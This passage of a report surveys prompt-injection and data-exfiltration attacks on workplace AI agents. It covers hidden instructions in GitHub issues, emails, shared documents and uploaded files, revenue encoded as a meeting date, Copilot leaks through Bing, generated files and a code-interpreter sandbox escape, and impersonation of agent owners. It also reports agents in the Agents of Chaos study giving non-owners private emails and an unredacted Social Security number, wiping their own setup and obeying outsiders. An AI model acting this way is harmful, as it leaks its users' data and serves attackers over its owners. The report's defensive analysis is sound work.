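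The gateway can filter only what passes through it. In Cline's case, the workflow copied the title directly into the instructions, so a filter on the agent's tools would never have checked it. GitHub therefore also limits what maintainers can copy directly into the instructions.

Like lockdown mode, the filter gets in the way of sorting strangers' issues and may let through a coworker with write access. For that sorting, a setting that limits which repositories the agent can access may be more useful. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes such a setting. If a maintainer sets it to public repositories only, the agent can read every stranger's issue and still has no private file to leak.

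### How common the pattern is

The cases above involve a handful of repositories, several of them built for the purpose. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for the same weakness across GitHub. They assume an attacker who can open issues, submit pull requests or post comments but can't change the project's workflows, settings or secrets.

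The researchers first examined 1,033 actions that appeared to use AI. Actions are ready-made components that maintainers combine into workflows. The researchers used a language model to extract the relevant settings from each action's description. Two of them checked 100 of the resulting records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions (2%) had a setting to control who could start them.

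Next, they collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and built a program to trace text through them. The program marks everything an outsider can write, such as an issue's title, as tainted. It follows that text from step to step and raises an alert in two situations:

- The text reaches the instructions of an agent that can act, as in Cline's workflow.
- The text reaches a language model, and a later step uses the model's answer to run a command or change something in the repository.

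The second situation can arise even when the model has no tools. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository. A model read each new issue and suggested labels, which a later job applied, so an issue's author could influence the labels by influencing the model's answer.

Before reporting a path, the program checks whether a guard already blocks it, such as a list of permitted users. It found tainted paths in 881 workflows, of which 362 had an effective guard. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows they collected. Other people had already reported 153 of these, which remained unfixed, and the other 343 were new.

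Issues were the source in 86.5% of the exploitable cases. In 84.5%, the danger came from a later step that trusted the model's answer. Four existing scanners found none of these, and the best of them found 78 of the 496 cases overall. The comparison favours the new program because all 496 cases came from its own reports. To look for cases the program had missed, the researchers sampled 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found 13 real ones.

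"Exploitable" here means that the researchers found an open path from an outsider's text to a consequential step. It is not a measured success rate, because a model might still ignore the planted text. The most common effect, in 78.8% of cases, was a change on GitHub, which can be as minor as a wrong label or comment. But 61.9% involved running commands or tools, the kind of access that made the Cline attack possible.

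The accepted or fixed cases range from the Codex repository, with more than 75,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), to a repository with no stars. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new cases, in repositories that had stars or had successfully run a workflow. For 102 of these, the maintainers offered no private way to report a security problem. The researchers formally reported the other 85 and received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 cases.

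Of the 881 workflows with a tainted path, 335 benefited from a check that the action's maker had built in, while only 56 had an effective check written by the workflow's own maintainer. This supports the researchers' advice that action makers should build in a check on who starts the action and turn it on by default. Google's Gemini action originally had no such default, and one of Google's official example workflows was vulnerable until the researchers reported it. That workflow sorted issues on a schedule, so a check on who started it would have had no person to examine.

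Wang and colleagues also advise maintainers to give the agent an issue's number instead of copying its text into the instructions, and to let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the stranger's words from the maintainer's, but the model still reads the stranger's words and may follow them. Restricting the model's answers, as they also advise, gives stronger protection. If a workflow accepts only labels from a fixed list, even an attacker who fully controls the model's answer can only choose the wrong label.

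## Shared documents and email replies: attackers who receive the agent's output

A workflow that sorts GitHub issues can restrict a model to a fixed list of labels, but an email assistant has to write free text, which goes to the person whose message it has just read. If that person planted an instruction in the message, they receive the result in the reply and don't need a malicious link or a public comment to collect it.

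Bhatt and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who want assistants to check the permissions of everyone in an exchange, base much of their case on an attack like this. In their scenario, Bob can email Alice but can't read her mailbox or documents, which her assistant searches to help with replies. In what the researchers call agentic mode, the assistant shows Alice each draft and she decides whether to send it. In fully agentic mode, it sends the reply itself.

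### How $7 million becomes 7 May

Bob sends Alice a short email asking her to name a day to meet. The email also contains an instruction that Alice can't see, perhaps because Bob wrote it in white on a white background or in invisible characters. The instruction is for Alice's assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose a meeting on the date that matches the number.

When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant searches her mailbox using both her request and Bob's email. Bob therefore supplies some of the search terms, whereas the attacker in the Slack case had to wait for someone to ask about the right key. The search finds a message that gives the revenue as $7 million. The assistant drafts a friendly reply suggesting 7 May, and when Alice sends it, Bob learns the revenue from the date.

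Alice read the draft before sending it, but a more careful reading would not have revealed the leak, because Bob had asked for a day and the draft gave one. Nobody could recognise the date as a revenue figure without seeing the hidden instruction. Alice might notice that she is busy on 7 May, but almost nothing else would look wrong to her. Security researchers call hiding a message inside an innocent one steganography.

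If she is busy and changes the date, Bob receives a wrong figure and can't tell it is wrong. He could ask again in a later email, using a different code, and compare the answers. Bhatt and colleagues describe the steps of the attack but give no success rate, so their example doesn't show how often an assistant would find the right figure and encode it correctly.

A date also can't carry much information. A month has at most 31 days, so each reply gives Bob about five bits (log₂ 31 ≈ 4.95). A random 20-character password made of letters and digits contains about 119 bits, so stealing one this way would take about 25 replies. But many valuable secrets are small. For example, whether the company plans to close Bob's office is a single bit, and he could learn it from whether Alice's reply suggests a morning or an afternoon.

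Bob may not need a code if the assistant sends replies without review. He could ask for the revenue directly, although a filter on outgoing mail might then detect the figure.

Alice would be more likely to notice the theft from a list of the items that went into the draft than from the draft itself. If the list included a message about Project X's revenue, she might well wonder what it had to do with choosing a day. As the Slack AI case showed, the software would have to build the list from its own records rather than from the model's citations.

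### The same attack between co-authors

Bhatt and colleagues describe a second version of the attack, in which two people write a document together. Bob hides his instruction in a document he shares with Alice. When Alice asks the assistant to improve the text, it adds a plausible sentence containing information from files that only she can open. Bob reads the sentence the next time he opens the document.

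Bob uses the same shared document to give the agent his instruction and to receive the information, as the attacker used their own ticket in the ServiceNow test. This attack is probably easier for Bob than the email attack. Alice doesn't have to send anything, so she may never check the text as she would before sending a message. If the editor saves changes automatically, Bob might read the new sentence before she has reviewed it, or find it in the document's history after she has deleted it. A ten-page report can also hide far more information than a two-line reply. Alice asked for new wording, so an unfamiliar phrase is unlikely to surprise her.

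### Why the wording doesn't reveal the attacker

Bhatt and colleagues argue that an assistant can't recognise the attack from the wording of the request, because Alice's manager might email her to ask for the same revenue figure. Ignoring all such requests would fail the manager, but answering them all would help Bob. The two requests differ in whether the person receiving the answer is entitled to it.

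This is more convincing for the request to look up the revenue than for the code. No manager would ask for revenue written as a meeting date, and few would write in invisible characters, so a detector could treat either as a warning sign. But Bob needs these tricks only to get past Alice and any filters. If the assistant sends replies by itself, he can write an ordinary visible request that matches the manager's word for word.

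The researchers also note that detectors miss some planted instructions, so a persistent attacker has a reasonable chance of getting one through. A filter on the assistant's output can search for revenue figures, but "7 May" isn't one, and even a filter that recognised the figure would have to check whether Bob may see it. The researchers add that the attack also works against systems that fix the agent's plan in advance.

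The check has to cover every recipient of the reply, not only the person who asked. Suppose the manager asks for the revenue and copies Bob on the email. The request is honest and the manager is allowed to see the figure, but a reply to everyone would also give it to Bob.

### The rule, with three recipients and four documents

Let P be the set of participants, meaning Alice and everyone who will receive what the assistant writes. Let R_p be the set of items that participant p may read. Under the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose, the software may place an item d in the model's input only if

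d ∈ R_p for every p in P.

The assistant may use only items that are in every participant's set. If Alice reviews drafts, the software must get her explicit consent before using any other item. If the assistant sends replies by itself, the software must leave such items out. For a shared document, P includes everyone who can read the document.

Suppose Alice is replying to three people. Bob is an analyst at her company, Charlie works in its finance department, and Dana works for a client. The assistant's search turns up four documents:

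| Document | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dana | Use in a reply to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price list | may read | may read | may read | may read | allowed |
| Project schedule | may read | may read | may read | no access | only if Alice consents |
| Revenue report | may read | no access | may read | no access | only if Alice consents |
| Salary file | may read | no access | no access | no access | only if Alice consents |

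If Alice removes Dana from the reply, the assistant can also use the schedule. If she writes to Charlie alone, it can use the revenue report too. Adding a recipient can only shrink the set of permitted documents or leave it unchanged. So if Charlie asks for the revenue and copies the other two, an assistant working without review must leave the revenue out, even though Charlie is allowed to see it. Alice would have to send it to Charlie separately.

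Under this rule, Bob's hidden instruction achieves nothing unless Alice consents. Without her consent, the software doesn't give the model the document, so even if the model follows the instruction completely, it has no revenue figure to turn into a date or any other code Bob invents. The researchers call the protection provable because it doesn't depend on spotting the instruction or on the model resisting it.

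Alice's consent is the weak point. A request to use the revenue report in a reply to Bob would tell her much more than a draft that mentions 7 May. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through, so some people would probably approve this too. Alice might also have a good reason to agree, such as a launch date in the report that Bob needs. The model would then receive the revenue along with the date and could encode the revenue in the reply.

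Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own documents. The model may reveal what it learned to anyone who uses it, so the researchers would limit access to people who may read every document in its training data. In the example, the company could train a model for all four people only on the price list, and only Alice could use a model trained on all four documents.

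Between these extremes, a model trained on the price list and the schedule could serve Alice, Bob and Charlie, and one also trained on the revenue report could serve Alice and Charlie. Each choice covers six permitted pairs of a person and a document, compared with four at either extreme. In graph theory, a group of people and documents in which every person may read every document is a biclique. Finding the largest one is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

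The researchers therefore use a shortcut. For each access control list in use at the company, they collect the documents everyone on it may read, then add anyone else who may read all of those documents. They choose the resulting group with the most permitted pairs. This works well when a few lists govern most of a company's files, as they often do. Microsoft offers an initial version of the method in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own data, but the rule for email replies and shared documents is a proposal.

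### What the rule costs

The assistant becomes less useful as more people have access to a document. When Alice asks it to improve a report that 300 people can open, it can use only items that all 300 are allowed to read, even if most of them never look at the report. It might then write little more than a public chatbot would, and Alice would have to add the project's details herself.

Outside recipients have almost no access. Suppose Dana asks when an order will arrive, and the date is in an internal spreadsheet. Alice may tell her, but the assistant can't use the spreadsheet without asking Alice first. An assistant that replies by itself would have to answer without the date. The company may also have no fine-tuned model that Dana is entitled to use. Bhatt and colleagues would then have the assistant use a general public model.

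Applied strictly, the rule makes even Bob's innocent question hard to answer. To suggest a meeting day, the assistant has to read Alice's calendar, which Bob can't open if he works elsewhere. A company could get around this by preparing items meant for sharing, such as a version of the calendar that shows only when Alice is free, but somebody would have to create them for each common kind of question and keep them free of anything confidential.

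The protection also depends on accurate access control lists. If an administrator has accidentally given Bob access to the revenue report, the check passes and the assistant may use the report. Bob might never have found it himself, but his email can get Alice's assistant to look for it. If the lists mistakenly deny access, the assistant withholds items that everyone should be able to read.

The lists can also change. Alice might add Dana to a reply after the assistant has drafted it from the schedule, so the software has to record what went into the draft and check again before sending. In a shared document, a sentence based on the schedule could still be there a year later, when the company gives Dana access. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the lists can be outdated or wrong and leave both problems to future work.

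In return, the rule prevents some accidents that no attack detector would catch. An assistant might put a confidential figure in a reply to Bob because it seemed relevant, even if Bob had planted nothing. The researchers warn that such leaks can happen in routine work, and cite a 2024 news report that customers had found Copilot could let them read HR documents and the chief executive's emails. For a company that worries more about careless disclosure than malicious colleagues, preventing such accidents may be the stronger reason to adopt the rule.

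### Atlassian Rovo: an uploaded file and an open web address

Security researchers have also found leaks in widely used assistants that search company files. In the two main cases from 2026, the attacker needs no account or other legitimate access, and so is not a low-privilege participant. The attacker also never appears as a recipient, which makes these cases a useful contrast.

Atlassian makes Jira, where companies track work as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Its AI agent, Rovo, works across both. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets and uploads a guide to managing a backlog, which contains hidden instructions. Rovo follows these instructions while searching Jira and Confluence for the task. It adds the contents of tickets and documents to the URL of the attacker's website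 and opens that URL. The attacker then finds the data in the website's log.

In this scenario, the attacker only has to publish a file that somebody will download and then upload to Rovo. Some feared the same route when Slack AI began reading files in 2024. PromptArmor says the source of the text doesn't matter, and that the attacker's instructions could also come from a customer's support ticket, a web page or a connector, which links Rovo to another company's product. A coworker could presumably use a Confluence page in the same way, though the demonstration doesn't include that.

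Rovo can leak anything it can access for the user, including data from connectors. It opens addresses without asking for approval, even ones it has just built from private data. Unlike the developer in the Slack case, the user doesn't have to click a link. If they reopen the chat later, they see Rovo's suggestions for their tickets and no sign of the theft.

PromptArmor found that the attack still worked with Rovo's web search disabled for the whole organisation, because the setting did not disable a separate tool that opens search results, and that tool was enough to send the data out. Rovo also displays images from addresses in its own answers, which gives an attacker a second possible way to collect data.

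PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the company and assigned a case number, but did not answer several follow-up messages over more than two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings. Atlassian did fix another leak in Rovo that summer. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 August that, before the fix, a single crafted link could make the assistant send out company data.

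### ReLeak: three ways out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a user's emails, files and meetings, had a similar weakness. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three ways to steal data through Copilot, all found by Cato AI Labs, the research group of the security company Cato Networks. Each begins with an email from the attacker, which the victim doesn't have to open. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other relevant items and follows the instructions in it.

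Anybody who can get an email into the victim's mailbox can therefore plant the text. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that Copilot searches only what the victim is allowed to read. The sender starts with the same access as Bob in the revenue example but doesn't need Alice to write back, because each of the three attacks has a return path through Microsoft's own systems.

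In the first attack, Copilot put confidential data into an image's address, and the victim's browser loaded the image automatically. Microsoft's Bing service then fetched the image and passed the data to the attacker's server, according to Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. CamoLeak also exploited an image service that the vendor trusted. Antipov notes that an earlier Copilot attack, SearchLeak, used a similar route through Bing but required at least one click. Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that the attack could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes.

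The second attack used Copilot's ability to create files. The planted text made it save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers contacted that address when they processed the new file in the background. In tests, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, too late for a user watching Copilot's answer to stop it. This happened even if the victim never opened the document.

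For the third attack, the researchers used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. The researchers broke this isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10 after a review. Antipov adds that agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, although nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

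Cato AI Labs used other AI agents to help find these weaknesses. Under the researchers' direction, the agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. An attacker could automate the same search, so a model that refuses most versions of an instruction may offer less protection than it once did.

Microsoft responded much more fully than Atlassian, though its last fix took roughly three months or more. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The fixes are on Microsoft's servers, so customers don't have to install anything. When the findings came out on 3 December, Cato knew of no customers who had been attacked.

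The same team, then called Aim Labs, had warned of this problem with an earlier attack named EchoLeak. Aim Labs (2025) reported that the attack could take any data from Copilot's input without relying on specific user behaviour, and that, to its knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented this. Microsoft later changed Copilot's protections, but they failed to block any of the three new attacks. Faisal quotes the researchers' judgement that "too little progress has been made," which is a fair description of the model's ability to resist planted instructions. Copilot's growth also contributed, since its new abilities to create files and run code each gave attackers another way to get data out.

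### When the attacker isn't on the recipient list

The participant rule would not have stopped either of these leaks if the software counted only recipients as participants. The user asked Rovo or Copilot a question and expected to be the only person to see the answer. With the user as the only participant, every item they may read passes the check, and the attacker receives the data through a web request that the check doesn't cover.

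Bhatt and colleagues define an active participant as any user involved in the interaction. A company could extend this definition to include the author of every message the assistant retrieves. Copilot would then have had no secrets to leak after retrieving the ReLeak email. But this would block ordinary work, as would limiting a help-desk agent to the rights of a ticket's author. If Alice asked Copilot to compare a supplier's offer with her budget, it could not use both.

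The software could also refuse to open a new web address once private data has entered the model's input, a rule adapted from one that a commenter suggested after the GitHub MCP leak. This would have blocked the Rovo leak. To block ReLeak, the rule would also have had to cover Bing, the background file service and the code interpreter, which Microsoft's engineers had reason to regard as internal.

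Official vulnerability records can help a company tell whether outsiders can exploit a Copilot flaw or only people with an account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) reproduces the record of a flaw that let an "unauthorized attacker" make Copilot disclose information. Lutra Security's *Microsoft M365 Copilot Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) shows the record of a flaw that required an "authorized attacker" with low privileges. Neither record mentions planted text, so they indicate what access an attacker needs but not how the attack works.

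A coworker attacking Copilot might not need any of the three routes that Microsoft closed, because they could get it to put the figures in a project update that Alice saves in the team folder. The participant rule would help here, as long as Alice tells the assistant where the update is going before it starts writing, because the software can look up who can open that folder.

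## Shared agents that take requests from everyone in the channel

Alice's agent takes requests only from her, so a coworker like Bob has to plant text for it to read. Many companies now run agents that take requests from everyone in a chat channel, and Bob can ask one of these directly for the salary figures.

Whether Bob gets the salaries depends on whose permissions the software checks and who has access to the file. The agent may use its own credentials, which can open the salary file even though Bob's account can't. Or it may correctly use Bob's permissions, but somebody shared the file with the whole company by mistake.

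### Borrowed credentials and overshared files

Goel describes a company-wide coding assistant that uses its own credentials to carry out requests from any developer. An intruder who takes over one junior developer's account can use the assistant to collect code from across the company, even though every part of the system is working as designed. Goel's experiment tested other risks and did not measure how often an assistant would comply with such requests.

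Goel recommends an on-behalf-of token, a credential that lets the agent act for the person asking without exceeding that person's rights. If Bob asks for a repository he can't open, the request fails whatever the model outputs. But the company has to manage these tokens, and the agent can do less on its own.

Overshared files explain a different kind of leak. According to the 2024 news report, employees could read HR documents and the chief executive's emails through Copilot. Copilot applies the asker's own permissions, so these employees presumably already had access and didn't know it.

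An overshared salary file is already in R_B, the set of items Bob can read. The assistant gives him no new access, but he can now learn what the file contains by asking what people earn, without knowing that the file exists or where to look.

An administrator can tell which problem a company has by trying to open the file with Bob's permissions, without using the agent. If the file opens, the company needs to correct the access control list, and an on-behalf-of token wouldn't help. If it doesn't open, the list is correct and the problem is the agent's credentials.

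### Why a vendor gives an agent its own accounts

Anthropic chose to give separate credentials to Claude Tag, the Slack agent it launched in June 2026. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) acknowledges that a channel member who can't open a repository can ask Claude to read it, if an administrator has given the channel access to it. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it necessary.

It gives two reasons. Agents now schedule their own tasks and respond to events long after the person who asked has logged off. Several people may also direct the same piece of work. If three engineers and a product manager are fixing a bug together, no one person's permissions are always the right ones to use.

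Separate accounts also limit some of the attacks in earlier sections. Tenable points out that people who direct Claude Tag in a channel can't bring their own privileges with them, whereas the administrator in the ServiceNow test did. An attacker who plants a message in the channel can therefore reach only what the channel's administrator gave it access to, even if the chief executive starts the run. But Bob can reach the same things by asking the agent.

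Anthropic says a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents", but this depends on how the administrator sets up the connections. Tenable reports that for services such as Google Drive, Claude Tag reuses the login of the administrator or owner who connected them. If that person used their everyday account, others in the channel might be able to reach that person's files.

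### Agents of Chaos: twenty researchers and six agents

Some shared agents have no outside check on who is asking, so the model decides whether to comply. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six such agents built with OpenClaw. Each had its own virtual machine and lasting memory, and was connected to email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave.

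Each agent had an owner, who set it up and kept administrative control. Everyone else was a non-owner. The agents' instructions named the owner, but the agents had no reliable way to verify who was speaking.

Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. When a non-owner asked them to list, create and transfer files on their owner's machine, they carried out most of the requests, although these served no purpose for the owner. Another agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5. A researcher complained to it about lost emails, accused it of violating privacy and said that time was running out. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the full text of nine.

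To test how the agent Jarvis handled sensitive data, the researchers gave it a fictional owner and put a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number. But when the non-owner asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it unredacted, including the Social Security number.

Non-owners could also do damage without obtaining any information. One asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it wiped its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Another non-owner told two agents to keep answering each other, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens of the owner's budget.

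The agents did refuse many requests:

- An agent would not forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher explained that it was a harmless exercise.
- An agent rejected instructions in encoded text, in an image and in fake administrator commands, including more than 14 variations of the fake commands.
- Jarvis would not change a bank account number in a stored email, although it had already disclosed the email to the same person.
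- Doug would not arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address in the course of refusing.

Most of these requests look like attacks, whereas asking to see an email looks like ordinary office work. This difference explains much of the pattern, but a request's appearance is a poor basis for access control, because Bob can word an improper request as innocently as a proper one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lack a "stakeholder model", a consistent picture of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully.

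Their decisions were also inconsistent. Doug and Mira had the same owner and the same underlying model, but when a researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira on Discord that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues didn't set out to measure how often, and they didn't record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The software was early-stage and often broke down, and few companies would give an office agent unrestricted command access. The tests also differed from agent to agent, so the results can't show whether Claude or Kimi is safer. Still, Jarvis needed to comply only once to give away the bank details, which is a good reason not to make a model's judgement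 the only barrier.

### What an agent needs to tell people apart

To treat Bob and Alice differently, an agent needs a sender identity verified by the chat platform, rules for what each sender may ask it to do, and separate memory for each person. *Agents of Chaos* and several flaws in OpenClaw's Slack connection show what goes wrong without them.

**Sender identity.** A chat message carries a display name, which users can often change, and an account ID, which they can't. In one test, an agent named Ash refused a researcher, who then changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. In the same channel, Ash refused again because the account ID hadn't changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. There, Ash accepted them as Chris, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

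Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's account ID in the agent's instructions. A stronger version would have ordinary software check the sender's account ID before the message reaches the model, so that a convincing tone makes no difference. But the software has to compare the right field. GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw's list of permitted Slack senders could match display names, so somebody who changed their name to one on the list could pass the check.

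A verified ID shows which account sent a message, but not who was using the account. Another researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused to help. But they confirmed their decision by asking the person using the Discord account whether they were the real owner, and an impostor would also have said yes. An owner who had lost the account would have had no way to convince the agents.

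**A rule for each sender and action.** A correct sender ID protects an agent only where the software checks it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) reproduces the record of a flaw in OpenClaw's Slack connection before version 2026.8.1. Operators could list the people allowed to use an agent, but the connection didn't enforce the list in group direct messages.

Suppose Alice is on the list and Bob isn't. If both were in a group message with the agent, Bob could give it a task there and use the tools and data meant for Alice. He wouldn't have to plant any text or get Alice to do anything. The flaw is rated 8.7 out of 10 in the record, which lists the privileges an attacker needs as low. The damage would depend on what the operator had connected to the agent.

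A list of permitted senders also doesn't determine what each of them may do. *CVE-2026-28392* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes an earlier flaw in the same Slack connection. If an operator let anyone send the agent direct messages, the software also let all of them run privileged slash commands, which are typed commands that trigger a fixed function. An operator might well want every employee to be able to ask the agent questions, but that doesn't justify letting them all change how it runs.

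According to its security guidance, OpenClaw is designed as a personal assistant for one trusted operator or group. If people who don't trust each other can message the same agent, the operator should assume that they all share its full authority. The guidance recommends giving them separate installations with separate credentials. This is sound advice, but a company that follows it loses much of the benefit of a shared agent.

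**Separate memory.** What an agent remembers from one person can affect what it does for another. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could keep editing it without Ash's agreement. The researcher later added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the server.

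Agents can also fail to keep people's messages separate within a single conversation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) reports that before version 2026.4.2, OpenClaw loaded the earlier messages of a Slack thread, including those from people who weren't on its allowlist. Bob couldn't start the agent, but he could post in a thread and wait for Alice to reply there. The agent would then read his message along with hers, making the attack an indirect prompt injection.

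Claude Tag keeps a separate memory for each channel instead of each person, and Anthropic says that anyone in the channel can read and change it. A team can use this to get every report in the same format, but any member can also leave a standing instruction that affects the others' requests. Claude can also save notes for the whole workspace while it works in a public channel, and it reads these notes in private channels too, so an instruction from a public channel could reach a private one. Claude can't add to these notes from private channels, which helps keep private information from leaking.

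Separating memory by channel can also discard a useful warning. When a researcher posing as Chris contacted Ash in a new channel, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions. Notes stored under the sender's account ID would have been available there. Such notes need a size limit, though. At a researcher's request, Doug and Mira kept a file of their conversations with that person, and it grew with every exchange.

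### Slack Code and the permissions its agents use

These questions became more pressing on 20 August 2026, when Slack launched Slack Code, which brings coding agents into group chats. When somebody mentions an agent in a conversation, a new channel opens for the work. According to Slack (2026), the context of the original conversation carries over, and colleagues can join, add information and review the agent's changes. Available agents include Claude, Devin, GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Vercel's agent.

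Wright (2026), in *Slack Has (of Course) Launched a Vibe Coding Tool*, gives the example of a project manager who asks an agent to fix a bug without waiting for an engineer. The intended users include people like this manager, who may have no access to the code. Slack also plans to extend this approach to legal contract reviews and other office tasks, where the files may be more sensitive than code.

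Slack says that agents in these channels see only the conversations and information "they're allowed to see". If an agent has its own accounts, the agent's permissions set that limit, not Bob's. A company spokesperson told Wright that Slack Code also requires human approval for high-stakes actions such as merging code into a live product. That should help against tampering, but answering a question about a private repository may not count as high-stakes.

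Whose permissions apply depends on the agent and on where the person asks. Tenable reported in July that Slack's GitHub integration acts with the GitHub login of whoever types its command. In August, GitHub (2026) added Copilot to that integration and said it can use the conversation and "permitted GitHub context". Anthropic has each person run sessions under their own account in its separate Claude Code integration for Slack. For Claude Tag, Anthropic distinguishes between channels and direct messages:

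| Where Bob asks | Permissions the agent uses |
|---|---|
| Claude Tag in a channel or group message | Claude's own accounts, with the access an administrator chose |
| Claude Tag in a one-to-one message, with Bob's Claude account connected | Bob's |
| Claude Code in Slack | Bob's |
| Slack's GitHub command | Bob's |

Claude Tag can also use a person's own connections for a task in a channel, if that person agrees. Other people's requests in the same thread still run with the channel's access.

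By default, Anthropic lets anyone in a connected Slack workspace use Claude in the channels it has joined, even without a Claude account. Claude has no access to outside systems until an administrator connects them, but after that, people in a channel may be able to get company data through it. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* warns that whatever an administrator attaches to a public channel is available to anyone who joins it, which in most workspaces means every member.

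Administrators can set Claude's access for all channels whose names fit a pattern, such as those starting with "inc-" for incidents. Claude joins new public channels that match. An employee who can create or rename channels could therefore use a matching name to get the access meant for the incident team. Anthropic warns about renaming and advises administrators to keep powerful credentials out of broad patterns. It also warns against relying on written instructions to block an action, because these only guide the model.

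Anthropic is much stricter about guests, who are people from outside the company invited into particular channels. Claude doesn't work in a channel with a guest unless an administrator allows it. Even then, according to Anthropic, Claude won't search the workspace while the guest is there, because the results could include messages the guest can't see. This resembles the participant rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose, since it depends on who will read the answer as well as who asked. But guests can still use any connections attached directly to the channel, so the restriction doesn't cover everything Claude can read.

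To guard against coworkers, Anthropic advises administrators to give Claude the same access in a channel as the channel's least-privileged member. Suppose a channel includes Alice, who can open repositories A and B, and Bob, who can open only A. If the administrator gives Claude access to both, Bob can read B by asking Claude. Limiting Claude to A prevents this, but Alice then has to ask about B in a direct message or in a channel without Bob. The administrator also has to compare members' access again whenever somebody joins.

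In June 2026, Anthropic announced plans to add a check so that Claude would act only if both the channel's settings and the asker's own permissions allowed it. Bob's request for B would then fail, while Alice's would succeed. But Claude posts its answers in the channel, so Bob could still read what it tells Alice about B. To prevent this, the software would have to check the permissions of everyone in the channel or send Alice her answer privately.

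## How often attacks from inside a shared workspace succeed

Few of the demonstrations so far included a success rate. Yang and colleagues measured success rates with APEX-Harm, their set of tests in which an insider attacks a colleague's agent through shared files.

The study started with 15 tasks that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers had written for an earlier benchmark, five from each profession. In one task, the agent has to work out how much cash a company will have if supply delays postpone part of its capital spending. Each task comes with shared files, email, chat and a calendar, and a run averages about 57 turns.

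Yang and colleagues made 180 attack instances from these tasks and ran each on 12 models. Each instance combines a task, a way of reaching the agent and one of 24 goals, such as getting the agent to forward an email that contains a login code.

### Six kinds of attack

The attacks differ in what the attacker knows and what they may change. The rates are averages over the 12 models.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may change | Exposure rate | Success rate |
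|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted before the run | a few keywords about the task | adds a file, email, chat message or calendar entry | 89% | 23% |
| Script planted before the run | keywords, and how the agent's tools work | adds a script and a note about it | 88% | 29% |
| Instruction planted during the run | nothing about the task | alters shared files as the agent works | 62% | 17% |
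| Script planted during the run | how the tools work | alters shared files and adds a script | 49–58% | 20–25% |
| Replaced helper script | the task, and how the tools work | replaces a program the user tells the agent to run | not measured | 81–84% |
| Generic helper script | how the tools work | supplies a program the user tells the agent to run | not measured | 73% |

To plant anything during the run, the attacker needs a background program that monitors the shared folders and changes files the agent has opened. Many office accounts wouldn't allow such a program. In the last two attacks, the user mentions the script in their request without knowing the attacker controls it.

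A run counts as exposed if the attacker's instruction appears in anything the agent's tools return, even if the agent ignores it. An attack counts as successful only if the harm shows up afterwards, for example as an email in the attacker's mailbox.

For instructions planted before the run, dividing one rate by the other gives the success rate among agents that read the text:

23% ÷ 89% ≈ 26%

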